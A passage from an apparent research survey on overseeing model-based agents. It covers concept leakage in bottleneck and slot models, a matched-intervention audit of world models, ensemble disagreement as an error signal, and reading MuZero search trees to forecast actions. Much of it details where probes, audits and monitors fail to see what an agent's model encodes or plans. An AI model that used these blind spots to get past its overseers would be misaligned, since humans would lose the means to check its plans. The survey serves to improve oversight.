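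The edit that worked reliably needs an observation from the moment being edited. An overseer checking a plan doesn't have one, because that moment is in the future. Old observations are a poor substitute. When the researchers took the reference for DreamerV3 on Crafter from eight steps earlier, an immediate gain of 2.7 points became a loss of 0.5. An overseer can let the agent look at the table again before it plans, but has no similarly dependable way to repair step 10 of an imagined rollout.

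An overseer who edits a state should check the later predictions as well as the edited one. If somebody moves the vase from 4 to 5 in one part of the state while the model's memory still implies 4, the next few predictions may drift back to 4. *RolloutFaith* also trained an editor on its effects over the following four steps instead of on the edited step. This improved the later predictions in five of nine combinations, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the gain rose from 0.3 to 3.2 points. But for DIAMOND on CoinRun, it made the edited prediction almost 9 points worse.

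### What a slot shows without labels

A person can read some of an object-centric model's internal state without a probe, because each slot's mask shows where its object is. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* gives an example from a robot task with seven slots and 196 image patches. The largest slot covered 122 patches of table, and smaller ones closely fitted the cube, the goal marker and the arm.

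The mask shows only the vase's location and outline. To learn whether the vase is tipping or how fast it is moving, an overseer still has to train a probe on the slot's unlabelled vector or decode it into an image.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* argues that competition between slots also keeps their contents separate, because no slot can take in the whole image. Competition does divide the patches between slots, but it may not separate the information in them. The patches usually come from a vision network that has already mixed information from the surroundings into each one, so a patch in the middle of the vase may contain information about the cube beside it.

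### Leakage

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in *concept bottleneck models*. Such a model first predicts concepts that a person has named, such as "black wings", and then uses them to predict its final answer, such as the species of a bird. A reader should be able to follow the model's reasoning by looking at the concepts, unless their numerical values also encode other information.

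In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues gave an early and extreme example of concept scores carrying information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a model on images of handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, but reached 69%.

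The information got through because the scores were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it can get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" even though the answer is "no" for both. The second network learned to use such differences. Nobody had trained the concepts to help tell odd numbers from even ones, so the leakage did not come from pressure to do well on that task.

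Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ the model's number for it and y the final answer, the leakage about the task is

[I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative.

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the gripper is moving in every case, and a number labelled "gripper is moving" is 0.98 whenever the vase will stay up and 0.99 whenever it will fall. The true label is the same in every case, so it can't be used to predict whether the vase will fall. The number predicts this perfectly, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. An overseer who rounds the number sees "yes" each time and loses the information about the vase.

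A model can have leakage even when all its predictions are correct. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every final answer correctly, but one was trained with a tenth as much weight on learning the concepts. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a human supervisor might do when correcting a mistake. The model trained with less weight on concepts lost 67 percentage points of accuracy, while the other lost none. Its final stage had learned to rely on extra information in the predicted concept values, which the true values don't contain.

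*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses that name to identify people as male.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a component for containing its concept but not for excluding everything else. A component could therefore encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They add a network that predicts the component from the true concept alone, and penalise the encoder for deviating from that prediction. A component for the vase at position 4 would then have to stay the same wherever the gripper was. This requires the true value of each concept during training, which isn't available for slots learned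 from unlabelled images.

A model can also have a low leakage score even though its concepts reveal little about how it reached its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage scores for four kinds of concept model, and one scored near zero because it predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that must predict "reptile" without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information reaches the answer some other way. Such leakage is benign only if the model still responds properly when a person corrects a concept, and training can encourage this by including such corrections.

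This is a good argument about accuracy and correction, but it helps less with inspection. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning when concepts are missing, and replies that a model without leakage has the same limit. But the missing concept may be the one an overseer needs to check, such as the vase.

### Leakage in slots

Nobody names a slot's content during training, so leakage in a slot depends on the label an overseer gives it afterwards.

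Meivar and Avidan (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*. They took photographs with known object outlines, painted everything outside one object grey, and checked whether the object's vector still matched those of other objects in the same category. With slots from FT-DINOSAUR, a fine-tuned version of the DINOSAUR encoder, matching accuracy fell to 42.5% of its value with the surroundings visible. When they instead averaged the same network's features inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to 33.0% of its value with the surroundings visible.

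The slots look better by this measure only because their accuracy on the full images was 11.5 percentage points lower. The two methods tied on isolated objects. The slots therefore relied less on the surroundings but described the object itself no better, and more than half of their accuracy still depended on pixels outside the object.

Part of the loss comes from the grey paint. When matching failed in the main experiments, the vectors had become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds, which means that the description of the object included some of the grey. This complicates the exact percentages, but it is also evidence that the vectors absorb whatever surrounds the object. Accuracy fell most for small objects, which would include a vase across the room. On average, ten vision networks without slots kept 20% of their accuracy on the smallest third of objects and 80% on the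 largest third.

These tests used single photographs and no world model. In DLPWM, Ferraro and colleagues saw an object's numbers drift while the arm was still approaching, which suggests that something similar happens in agents. Some mixing is also useful for prediction. After the first push on the tabletop, a model could store in the vase's slot that the cube is now next to the vase, which would help the model predict the second push. An overseer's probe might then report that the vase is moving one step before it does.

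### Hybrids and programs

Some agents, such as OC-STORM, use object vectors alongside a whole-image latent. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the equivalent in concept models a bypass, a direct route from the input to the answer that avoids the named concepts. In OC-STORM, information about the vase could reach the predictions and the policy through the whole-image latent even if the object vectors contained nothing about it.

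A bypass also makes corrections ambiguous. Suppose an overseer changes the cube's vector from position 2 to position 3, but the whole-image latent still places the cube at 2. The next prediction could follow either one, and only an experiment on that model would show which.

Giving the model an extra latent for everything else may not keep that information out of the object vectors. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this idea in a concept model with two named concepts and a spare, unlabelled component for a third that the answer also depended on. The spare component did not reliably learn the third concept, and the named ones continued to carry information about each other. OC-STORM is partly protected from this because its segmentation network is frozen and cannot learn to encode hidden task information in the object vectors. It can still pass on any context those vectors already contained.

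STARWM closes the bypass by using its second stream, which covers the rest of the image, only to help reconstruct pictures during training. Imagined rollouts leave that stream out, so the predictions depend only on the regions that the model selected. By default, the model selects things that respond to the agent's actions or change predictably, so a vase that has never moved could end up in the second stream and be missing from the rollouts.

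A world model written as code has much less room for leakage. If the variable `vase` holds a whole number from 0 to 6, it has no spare decimals that could encode the position of the cube. Parisini and colleagues likewise treat concept models with strict yes-or-no values as free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a good deal of information about an image.

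### Labels, coverage and faithfulness

Reading properties from slots should take fewer labels than reading them from an entangled state. An overseer needs twelve probes to read four properties of three objects from an entangled state. Slots all have the same format, so four probes might work for every object, including any that appear later. But someone also has to identify which slot holds a given object, such as a vase, and do it again if the objects switch slots. Zhang used 10,000 labelled frames per game, which takes no extra labelling work only when an emulator supplies the labels.

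The best argument for slots is coverage: a slot can show an object that nobody thought to look for, such as the rug, provided the rug gets its own slot. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An entangled model with a decoder, such as DreamerV3, can also reconstruct a rug without labels, but only as part of the whole scene. However, object vectors alone cover walls and open space poorly, as they did in OC-STORM.

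No one has shown that readings from either kind of model are faithful, meaning that they match what the model uses. Direct tests of entangled models show that information is often present, but that edits based on it seldom have the intended effect. Slots make it obvious where to edit an object-centric model, since an overseer can replace the vase's slot and leave the others as they are. But if the cube's slot contains traces of the vase's old position, the edited state will be inconsistent. *RolloutFaith* did not include an object-centric model, so its results don't show whether slots would make corrections last longer.

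Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*. They trained models with and without slots on five sets of videos and found that the models without slots often predicted as well or better. To see whether those models separated objects internally, they changed one object in a scene and used a linear classifier to identify it from the change in the latent state. With the most training data, the classifier was right almost every time in simple scenes and about 70% of the time in harder ones, including a scene with four objects, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

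The objects still shared numbers in the latent state, but a classifier can still tell objects apart if moving each one changes the shared numbers differently. In the mixed encoding of the tabletop, moving the vase by one position changes the three numbers by 1, 0 and 2, while moving the cube by one position changes each of them by 1. Saanum and colleagues also found that learning to predict the next state mattered, as a similar network trained only on still images did little better than chance.

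So an entangled model can keep objects distinguishable without slots, at least in fairly simple scenes. But the classifier identifies which object changed, not where it is or what will happen to it, and it is subject to the same objection as any probe. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained an entangled and an object-centric agent on the same data, given an overseer the same number of labels for each, and then checked both the readings and the effects of editing one object during an imagined rollout.

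## Do the model's predictions show what an action would do?

If a probe finds the vase at position 4, an overseer learns where the model places the vase now, but not whether the model will correctly predict how it moves when the agent pushes. The encoder computes the present state from an image and the transition model predicts what follows, so one can be accurate while the other is not.

In the mixed encoding used earlier, the state (2, 3, 4) becomes the numbers 9, −1 and −5, and a probe recovers the vase's position exactly. A push from there should add 3, 0 and −1 to these numbers, which puts the vase at 5. Suppose the transition model instead adds 2, 0 and 1, which is the right change for a push that moves only the gripper and the cube. The probe then correctly decodes the vase's position in the predicted state as 4, but the prediction itself is wrong.

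A model can have low prediction error on recordings and still get the effects of the agent's actions wrong, because much of a scene stays the same whatever the agent does. A more direct check is a *matched intervention*, which applies the same action from the same starting state in both the environment and the model, then compares the effects.

### A three-stage audit

Vakalis built an audit around matched interventions. The auditor picks a quantity, a number of steps, and a set of starting states and actions, then trains a probe on states that the model encodes from real observations. The audit has three stages:

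1. *Capture.* Can the probe read the quantity from real starting states it has not seen before?
2. *Real effect.* The auditor carries out the actions in the environment and encodes the outcomes. Can the same probe detect the difference that the actions made?
3. *Propagation.* The model predicts the outcomes of the same actions without seeing any new observations. Does the effect that the probe reads from these imagined outcomes match the real one?

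The propagation result counts only if the model passes the other two stages, since otherwise an error in the probe could explain it. For example, a probe with a typical error of half a position can distinguish a vase at 0 from a vase at 5, but it can't reliably detect a nudge of a tenth of a position. Vakalis also fixes the probe and the pass marks before scoring a model, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

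The audit grades effects with R². Earlier in this report, an R² of 0 meant doing no better than always predicting the average. Vakalis treats a score below 0 as worse than predicting that the action has no effect, which corresponds to

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared real effects).

Suppose an auditor tries four pushes from different starting states and records how far the vase moves:

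| Push | Real movement | Predicted movement | Squared error | Squared error if we predict no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | 2 |

R² is 1 − 6/2 = −2, so the predictions are less accurate than assuming that pushes never move the vase. Measured against the average movement of 0.5, the same predictions would score −5. An overseer using this model would get a false alarm about push A and no warning that pushes B and D move the vase towards the edge.

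### Accurate rewards, wrong effects

Vakalis first used a coarser score, which measures the total error in a model's predictions of several task quantities without separating the three stages. The tests covered five released TD-MPC2 models of different sizes, all controlling a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Agents whose models had larger errors tended to earn less reward, with a rank correlation of −0.90. With five models, this means that swapping two neighbours in the reward ranking would make it the exact reverse of the error ranking. The error in predicted reward barely differed between models, ranging from 0.03 to 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had some of the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of task quantities, and its performance collapsed.

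Other checks based on value also miss errors that don't affect value. Vakalis ranked the five models by how consistent their values were under the Bellman update, and this ranking agreed only weakly with the one based on task quantities (a correlation of 0.30). When the task-quantity ranking counted only errors that affect value, the two rankings matched exactly. We would expect this from value equivalence.

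Training on rewards didn't prevent the errors either. Three LeWorldModel models trained on Cheetah without rewards had less than half the coarse error of a TD-MPC2 model trained on the same task with rewards (0.38 against 0.84). The two designs also receive different kinds of input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

LeWorldModel then did very badly in the three-stage audit. On Cheetah, the quantity was the speed of the robot's torso after five steps. Vakalis also audited PreJEPA, which predicts features from the frozen DINOv2 network, and repeated the LeWorldModel audit on Finger Spin, where a robot finger spins an object on a hinge. These are the R² values:

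| Task and models | Capture | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel models | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel models | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, all three LeWorldModel models predicted the effects of actions far less accurately than a model that always predicts no effect. Their predicted state changes still pointed in roughly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity to the real changes of between 0.85 and 0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that affected torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

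Any score that averages over the whole state can hide an error in the one object an overseer cares about. Suppose a push changes the three numbers that stand for the gripper, the cube and the vase by 3, 3 and 1, and the model predicts changes of 3, 3 and −1. The cosine similarity between the actual and predicted changes is (9 + 9 − 1)/19, or 0.89, although the model predicted that the vase would move in the wrong direction.

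PreJEPA's errors were milder. It shrank the predicted effects towards zero, so its forecasts were about as accurate as always predicting no effect. That may not reassure an overseer much, because a model that underestimates every effect would predict that the vase stays where it is.

The LeWorldModel scores on Cheetah call for some caution because the probe explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in the effects, even when it read the real outcomes. Finger Spin is a better test because the probe worked much better there. The three models in that test had the same design and differed only in random seed, but one did worse than predicting no effect, while the other two had some predictive value. An overseer therefore can't audit one trained model and assume that the result holds for another of the same design.

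In these three sets of tests, the imagined outcomes were reliably less accurate than the probe's readings of the real outcomes in every case that reached the propagation stage. Some audits ended before that stage. In one test of three TD-MPC2 runs, the probe failed every time, either at capture or at detecting the real effect, so the audit could not assess the imagined outcomes.

### Where to read DreamerV3

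The audit's result also depends on which part of the latent state the auditor reads. Vakalis compared six sources in four trained DreamerV3 models. Only the posterior distribution carried the current task quantities well enough, and only its raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, passed in all four models. The code that the agent samples from this distribution failed, as did the most likely code, the recurrent memory, and the memory and sampled code combined. Drawing up to 1,024 samples didn't close the gap.

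This makes oversight harder, because an imagined rollout has no posterior. It continues from the sampled code and the memory, both of which failed the test. Vakalis didn't test DreamerV3's forecasts, so an auditor might still find useful information in the prior at each imagined step.

Vakalis acknowledges limits to all these results. The full audits cover two simulated tasks, with one quantity each and a horizon of five steps. Of 32 systems surveyed, only the five PreJEPA models met all the study's original criteria. The results don't rank designs or show that choosing a model by its audit score would give a better agent. A more flexible probe might also find information that these probes missed.

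### Why shuffling the actions is not enough

An easier check is to replace the recorded actions with random or shuffled ones and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the model appears to have learned that actions matter. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this check can detect effects that don't exist.

Checking whether predictions get worse when the actions are shuffled can give a false positive if each action depends on earlier ones. Suppose an operator hit a vase hard a few seconds ago and it is slowly toppling, but the model sees only the last frame, in which the vase still looks upright. The operator tends to push several times in a row, so further pushes are a clue that there was an earlier one. The model can learn to predict a fall from those later pushes, even though they make no difference. Shuffling the actions removes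 the clue and makes the predictions worse, so the check reports an effect. In simulations where the tested actions had no effect, Xu and colleagues found that such checks reported an effect in up to 249 of 256 runs.

Their alternative requires knowing the random rule that chose the actions. The tester draws other action sequences that the rule could have produced after the same history, and checks whether the model predicts the real outcome better with the real actions than with the drawn ones. In tests of DIAMOND on three Atari games, adding up the scores of all the pixels detected no effect in any of 96 cases where actions mattered, because an error shared by many pixels was counted many times. A score that allowed for shared errors detected the effect in all 96.

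This kind of test can show that actions affect the outcome and that the model has captured some of that effect, but not that the predicted effect has the right size or direction, so it doesn't replace a matched intervention.

### Can disagreement warn of a bad forecast?

An overseer can't run a matched intervention on every plan, because that would mean carrying out the plan in the real environment before deciding whether to allow it. They need a warning sign from the model itself, and the usual one is *ensemble disagreement*. Developers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and compare their predictions. If five copies predict that the vase will be at 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1, they agree closely, but if the predictions range from 3 to 6, at least some must be wrong.

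Agreement among the five copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all learned from the same data and may share a mistake. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among the PreJEPA models ranked their prediction errors. The rank correlation was 0.678 for states and actions like those of an agent doing the task, but only 0.027, or practically no relationship, for random behaviour. Disagreement therefore stopped indicating error in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer most needs a warning.

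Disagreement predicted error better in some other tests. On a set that combined familiar and less familiar conditions, its correlation with error was 0.776 for new TD-MPC2 runs and 0.417 for new LeWorldModel runs. When Vakalis added a measure of how far a state lies from the training data, these correlations fell to 0.756 and 0.388, although the same addition had helped slightly with PreJEPA. Disagreement alone is the better default, but an overseer would have to check how well it works for each model.

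*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied 50-step imagined rollouts from the type of recurrent model that Dreamer uses, on four simulated control tasks. It found that disagreement reflects the uncertainty of a single prediction but doesn't reliably reflect the error that builds up over a rollout. Disagreement can even fall while the predicted state drifts further from the real one.

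Berger and colleagues argue that this happens because imagined states tend to drift towards regions that were well covered in training. Suppose the agent pushes an unusually tall vase, and the rollout gradually turns into a familiar scene with an ordinary vase standing upright. All five copies were trained on many such scenes and predict similar outcomes, although the real vase has fallen. In contrast, when a model worked directly on joint positions and speeds, its errors made the rollouts visibly unstable and increased the disagreement between copies. The evidence for the drift comes partly from plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

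The familiar regions may also be ones where the agent earns a lot of reward, in which case the model overestimates the return. An overseer would then see a confident forecast of success, and the disagreement would not indicate that it is wrong.

### What if the agent had done something else?

After an accident, an overseer may want to know whether another action would have prevented it. A model may not show this even if it correctly predicts the average effect of every action.

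Suppose a gentle push and a firm push each topple the vase half the time, depending on an invisible wobble in the table. In one world, the same wobbles topple the vase under both pushes. In another, the wobbles that topple it under a gentle push are exactly those that leave it standing under a firm one. Recordings from the two worlds look the same, because each push topples the vase 50% of the time in both. But when a gentle push has toppled the vase, a firm push in its place would also have toppled it in the first world and would have left it standing in the second.

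*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a perfect model of recorded transitions doesn't determine what another action would have done under the same hidden disturbance. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) conclude that a planner can learn from recordings the average benefit of switching to another action, but not how often the switch would do harm. The frequency of harm may matter more than the average benefit when a decision affects something irreplaceable.

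A simulator removes the difficulty, because it can return to a saved state and repeat the same random disturbances with a different action.

### Training on matched interventions

Resani and Shi use this ability for training. Their method, Do-JEPA, runs a saved simulator state forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action such as doing nothing. The model learns to predict both futures and the difference between them. On the tabletop, the difference between pushing and waiting is (1, 1, 0) when starting from (1, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 1) when starting from (2, 3, 4).

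In a model with slots, the two futures also show where an action has its first effect and how the effect spreads. Resani and Shi tested this on a small artificial system with four objects and three irrelevant variables. The irrelevant variables were correlated with the actions during training, and the test reversed the correlation. A model that had to send each action into a single slot selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. Training it with labels for which slot changed first raised its accuracy to 99.95%, but Resani and Shi changed another setting at the same time, which may explain part of the improvement.

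Prediction error did not reveal this problem. An overseer who chose the model with the lowest error would have picked one that had no mechanism for locating where an action enters.

The method recovers the order of events only if the observations are frequent enough. When two stages of a chain reaction fell within one observed step, the score for identifying direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.549 (1 is perfect). The tabletop would have this problem too, because a push moves the gripper, the cube and the vase in a single step. The two futures therefore can't show whether the gripper moved the vase directly or through the cube.

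The results from images are less favourable to slots. One test used frozen slots in the task with the T-shaped block. It compared Do-JEPA with Causal-JEPA-style masking and with a control that trained on the same pairs of futures as Do-JEPA but treated them as separate examples. For pushes that moved the block, the error in the predicted effect was 20.3 pixels with masking, 17.9 with Do-JEPA and 16.8 with the control. Training on the results of interventions clearly helped, but explicitly learning the difference between paired futures did not improve on treating them as separate examples.

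Learning the difference helped most clearly in LeWorldModel, which has no slots. There, Do-JEPA reduced the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's latent space, by 28.4% compared with a control that had the same data. Measured by the block's actual movement, the improvement was 13.5% when both training and testing used natural sequences of actions. When the training actions came from an artificial mixture instead, Do-JEPA did about 6% worse than the control on natural sequences. An overseer would therefore want the training interventions to resemble the actions the agent will consider.

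In a second simulated environment, where a robot finger pushes a block, Do-JEPA reduced the effect error by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions more than 50% less accurate. Adding the method to an already trained model avoided this loss of accuracy and still reduced the effect error by about 13%.

Better predictions of effects did not lead to better planning. Retraining all of a released LeWorldModel with Do-JEPA cut its planning success from 94% to 54%, and the control's success fell almost as far, to 58%. A small add-on that left the original model unchanged kept success within 3 percentage points of the original over 600 attempts, but did not raise it.

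The main obstacle outside simulation is that nobody can return a real table to exactly the same state and repeat the same disturbances. A robot could try two actions from similar starting positions, but some of the difference between the outcomes would come from chance.

### Adding a causal graph

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal component to existing world models. The component rewrites the latent state as a set of variables connected by a learned graph without loops. When the simulator's true state is available, training also uses it to tie these variables to physical quantities.

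To test a model, researchers change one variable in the simulator, such as an object's position, and simulate the next image. The model must then pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. The largest gains came in a simulation of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. One model's accuracy rose from 11% to 41%, and the average relative gain over eight models was 102.5%. Average accuracy rose from about 12% to 24%, and two of the eight models account for two thirds of that increase.

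Across all four test environments, accuracy improved in 21 of 32 comparisons, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. In a simulated chemistry task, one model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.9%. Accuracy on long rollouts of ordinary events sometimes fell as well. In the chemistry task, another model's accuracy after ten steps fell from 78.2% to 25.3%.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. Ding and colleagues train their version in three stages, and they also tested this training without the causal component. For one model in the gravity simulation, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 27.7% with the new training alone, and to 31.0% with the causal component added. Most of the gain therefore came from the training. However, another table in the same paper gives only 15.0% for what appears to be the same model with the causal component, so the total gain is also uncertain.

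Links that exist only during contact are also hard to represent with a fixed graph. FCDL addresses this by switching between several graphs. WhatIf, by Yang and colleagues, generates a new graph for each action it considers and keeps its estimates of hidden properties such as mass and friction the same across all of them. On the tabletop, an overseer could compare the graph for pushing with the graph for waiting and see that only the first connects the cube to the vase.

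### A fair test of structure

None of these studies compares structured and undivided models fairly. Vakalis did not audit any model with slots. Resani and Shi tested both kinds, but with different tasks, training and measurements. Ding and colleagues changed the training procedure along with the structure.

Kim proposes a test that could settle whether explicit structure helps models predict the effects of interventions. Researchers would train undivided, object-centric and causal models with the same data and computing power, then test them on interventions missing from the training data. These would include new actions, changes to objects or hidden properties, and actions with delayed effects. If the undivided models did as well as the others, Kim writes, the case for explicit structure would be "overstated". Kim expects the undivided models to handle familiar changes of action but to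 do much worse with new objects and delayed effects.

In the tabletop example, every model could train on pushes with one cube. The auditor would then remove the cube, add a second one or move the vase by hand, and compare the predicted and real movements of each object. The computing budget would have to include any pretraining of the slot encoder, and each model would need the same number of labelled examples for its probes. Otherwise a structured model might do better because of extra computation or labels.

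An auditor could directly compare the predictions of a program with named variables with reality, without using a probe. That makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. The program that Bai fitted to the block-pushing task was readable but badly wrong about the effect of a push.

A tie in Kim's test would remove one reason to prefer structured models, which is that they are supposed to predict the effects of unfamiliar interventions more accurately. They might still be easier to inspect, but the test doesn't measure that.

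## Can an overseer see what the agent intends to do?

Even if a model correctly predicts what every push would do, an overseer still needs to know whether the agent is going to push. How much they can find out depends on how the agent chooses its actions:

| How the agent chooses | Examples | What exists at the moment of choice | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It searches a world model | MuZero, COMET | Possible futures with scores | Read the favoured future and the rejected ones |
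| It follows a policy trained on imagined rollouts | DreamerV3, SOLD | A probability for each action | Run the policy forward in the model to forecast its behaviour |
| It uses one network without an explicit world model | DRC | Internal activity that may contain a plan | Look for a plan with probes and test it by editing |

DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, is a game-playing network from 2019 that runs several rounds of internal computation before each action.

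### Reading a search tree

MuZero's search tree stores an average value and a visit count for each action tried during the search. The visit count is the number of simulations that passed through that action. On the tabletop, a finished search might show 45 visits to "push" and 5 to "wait". An overseer would learn that the agent is probably about to push, and could follow the most visited branch to see the agent's provisional plan.

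The overseer needs pictures of the states along the branch to find out whether the vase falls, but MuZero doesn't produce them. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to produce them and trained the agents on Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row) and three Atari games. Overall, these agents played about as well as agents without a decoder, so developers would lose little performance by including one.

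In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few predicted moves but blurry after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures of the present state. A small vase could be missing from the pictures in the same way.

The trees also contained impossible positions. In one Gomoku tree, some branches put a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after Black had won. In one of these, White then also completed a row of five. The value estimates still favoured Black, and they generally stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. MuZero can therefore choose a good move from a tree that looks partly nonsensical to a human reader.

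Guei and colleagues suggest that the agent copes because the search averages values over many states, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. They found this effect in Go but not in Pong, where the errors stayed within limits. An overseer who follows a single branch to see what happens to a vase does not benefit from this averaging.

Even with perfect pictures, a tree built from 800 simulations is too big to read in full. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, had a language model answer questions about a tree, such as why the agent moved left. They tried 21 questions on FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. The language model correctly identified the action in question 15 times, and 15 of its answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers were looking for.

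An explanation can mention the evidence and still get it wrong. In Lu and colleagues' sample answer, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The first figure would make moving down safer than the move the agent chose, which had a risk of 58.4%. The language model, Llama 3.3, is old, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a better language model wouldn't fix another limitation. If the tree contains too little information about an action, the system runs extra search from that point. The new branches can show what the agent would have found if it had searched further, but they played no part in its decision. No users have tested the system yet.

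### How much does the search decide?

MuZero's policy network suggests actions before the search begins, and its suggestions, called the *policy prior*, steer the search. At each point in the tree, the next simulation follows the action with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found for action a so far, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it, N(a) is its visit count, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25.

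Suppose the policy network gives pushing a probability of 0.95 and waiting 0.05, and 15 of the first 16 simulations went to pushing. The second part of the formula is then 1.25 × 0.95 × 4/16 = 0.30 for pushing and 1.25 × 0.05 × 4/2 = 0.13 for waiting. Waiting gets the next simulation only if its average value is at least 0.17 higher than that of pushing. This advantage for pushing shrinks with more simulations, so a long search can select waiting even when a short one would select pushing.

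In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks. They set the score of an untrained policy to 0% and that of the full MuZero to 100%. Agents that used search throughout training but acted from the policy network alone reached a median of 90.3%. In a separate test of fully trained agents, searching before each action added 7.4 percentage points on average. Only Go and a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum benefited strongly from this search.

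Search can matter more than this in other settings. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents performed substantially better throughout training when they acted with search than when they acted from the policy network. The study trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks.

They also found that the model's value predictions were least accurate for sequences of actions that the agent rarely takes. To see how much the search relied on the policy prior, they gave all actions equal prior probability and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. Search then failed completely on two of the three tasks. With the policy prior restored, the search mostly explored action sequences for which the model was more accurate.

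This makes the rejected branches the least trustworthy part of the tree. An overseer who wants to know why the agent didn't wait will be reading predictions about an action the agent seldom takes, based on a few simulations at most.

The tree may also do little more than confirm what the policy network already favoured. The results from Hamrick and colleagues don't prove this, since two agents can earn similar scores with different actions. An overseer can check whether the search changed a particular decision by comparing the policy network's first choice with the agent's final choice. If they match, the agent might well have done the same without searching, and the reasons for its choice may lie mostly in its training.

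### Running a policy forward

DreamerV3 has no search tree to inspect, but an overseer can run its policy forward inside the world model. On the tabletop, this would show three pushes and a falling vase. The rollout predicts the agent's actions but does not cause them. The agent would still push if the rollout were deleted or edited so that the vase survived, whereas changing the scores in a searching agent's tree can change its action. The rollouts from training did shape the policy and could help to explain it if saved, but no single one is the reason for a particular push.

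Another option is to train the agent to answer questions. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, did this in small grid worlds, with questions such as which squares the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A network trained only on questions scored 0.99 out of 1 on reachability but had a return of only 0.31, while one trained only to act scored 0.72 on the same questions and had a return of 0.89. The first network's low return is unsurprising because it was never trained to act, but it shows that an agent can answer questions very well without using that knowledge to choose good actions. Training on both gave a reachability score of 0.97 and a return of 0.82, which is more encouraging, although an overseer would still have to check that the answers and the actions depend on the same knowledge.

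### Predicting the next five actions

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) directly compared plans with forecasts. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. MuZero and the newer Thinker search a world model, DRC may plan internally, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning. A separate neural network, the predictor, then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

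For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when it was given only the current state and action, and 87% when it was also given the most visited branch of the search tree. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

In a second test, the researchers painted one empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Plans helped answer this question too, but the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because those agents had no reason to keep track of the blue square. The tabletop agent also has no reason to keep track of the vase. MuZero did well partly because Chung and colleagues had trained its world model to predict the whole image, which the standard version is not trained to do.

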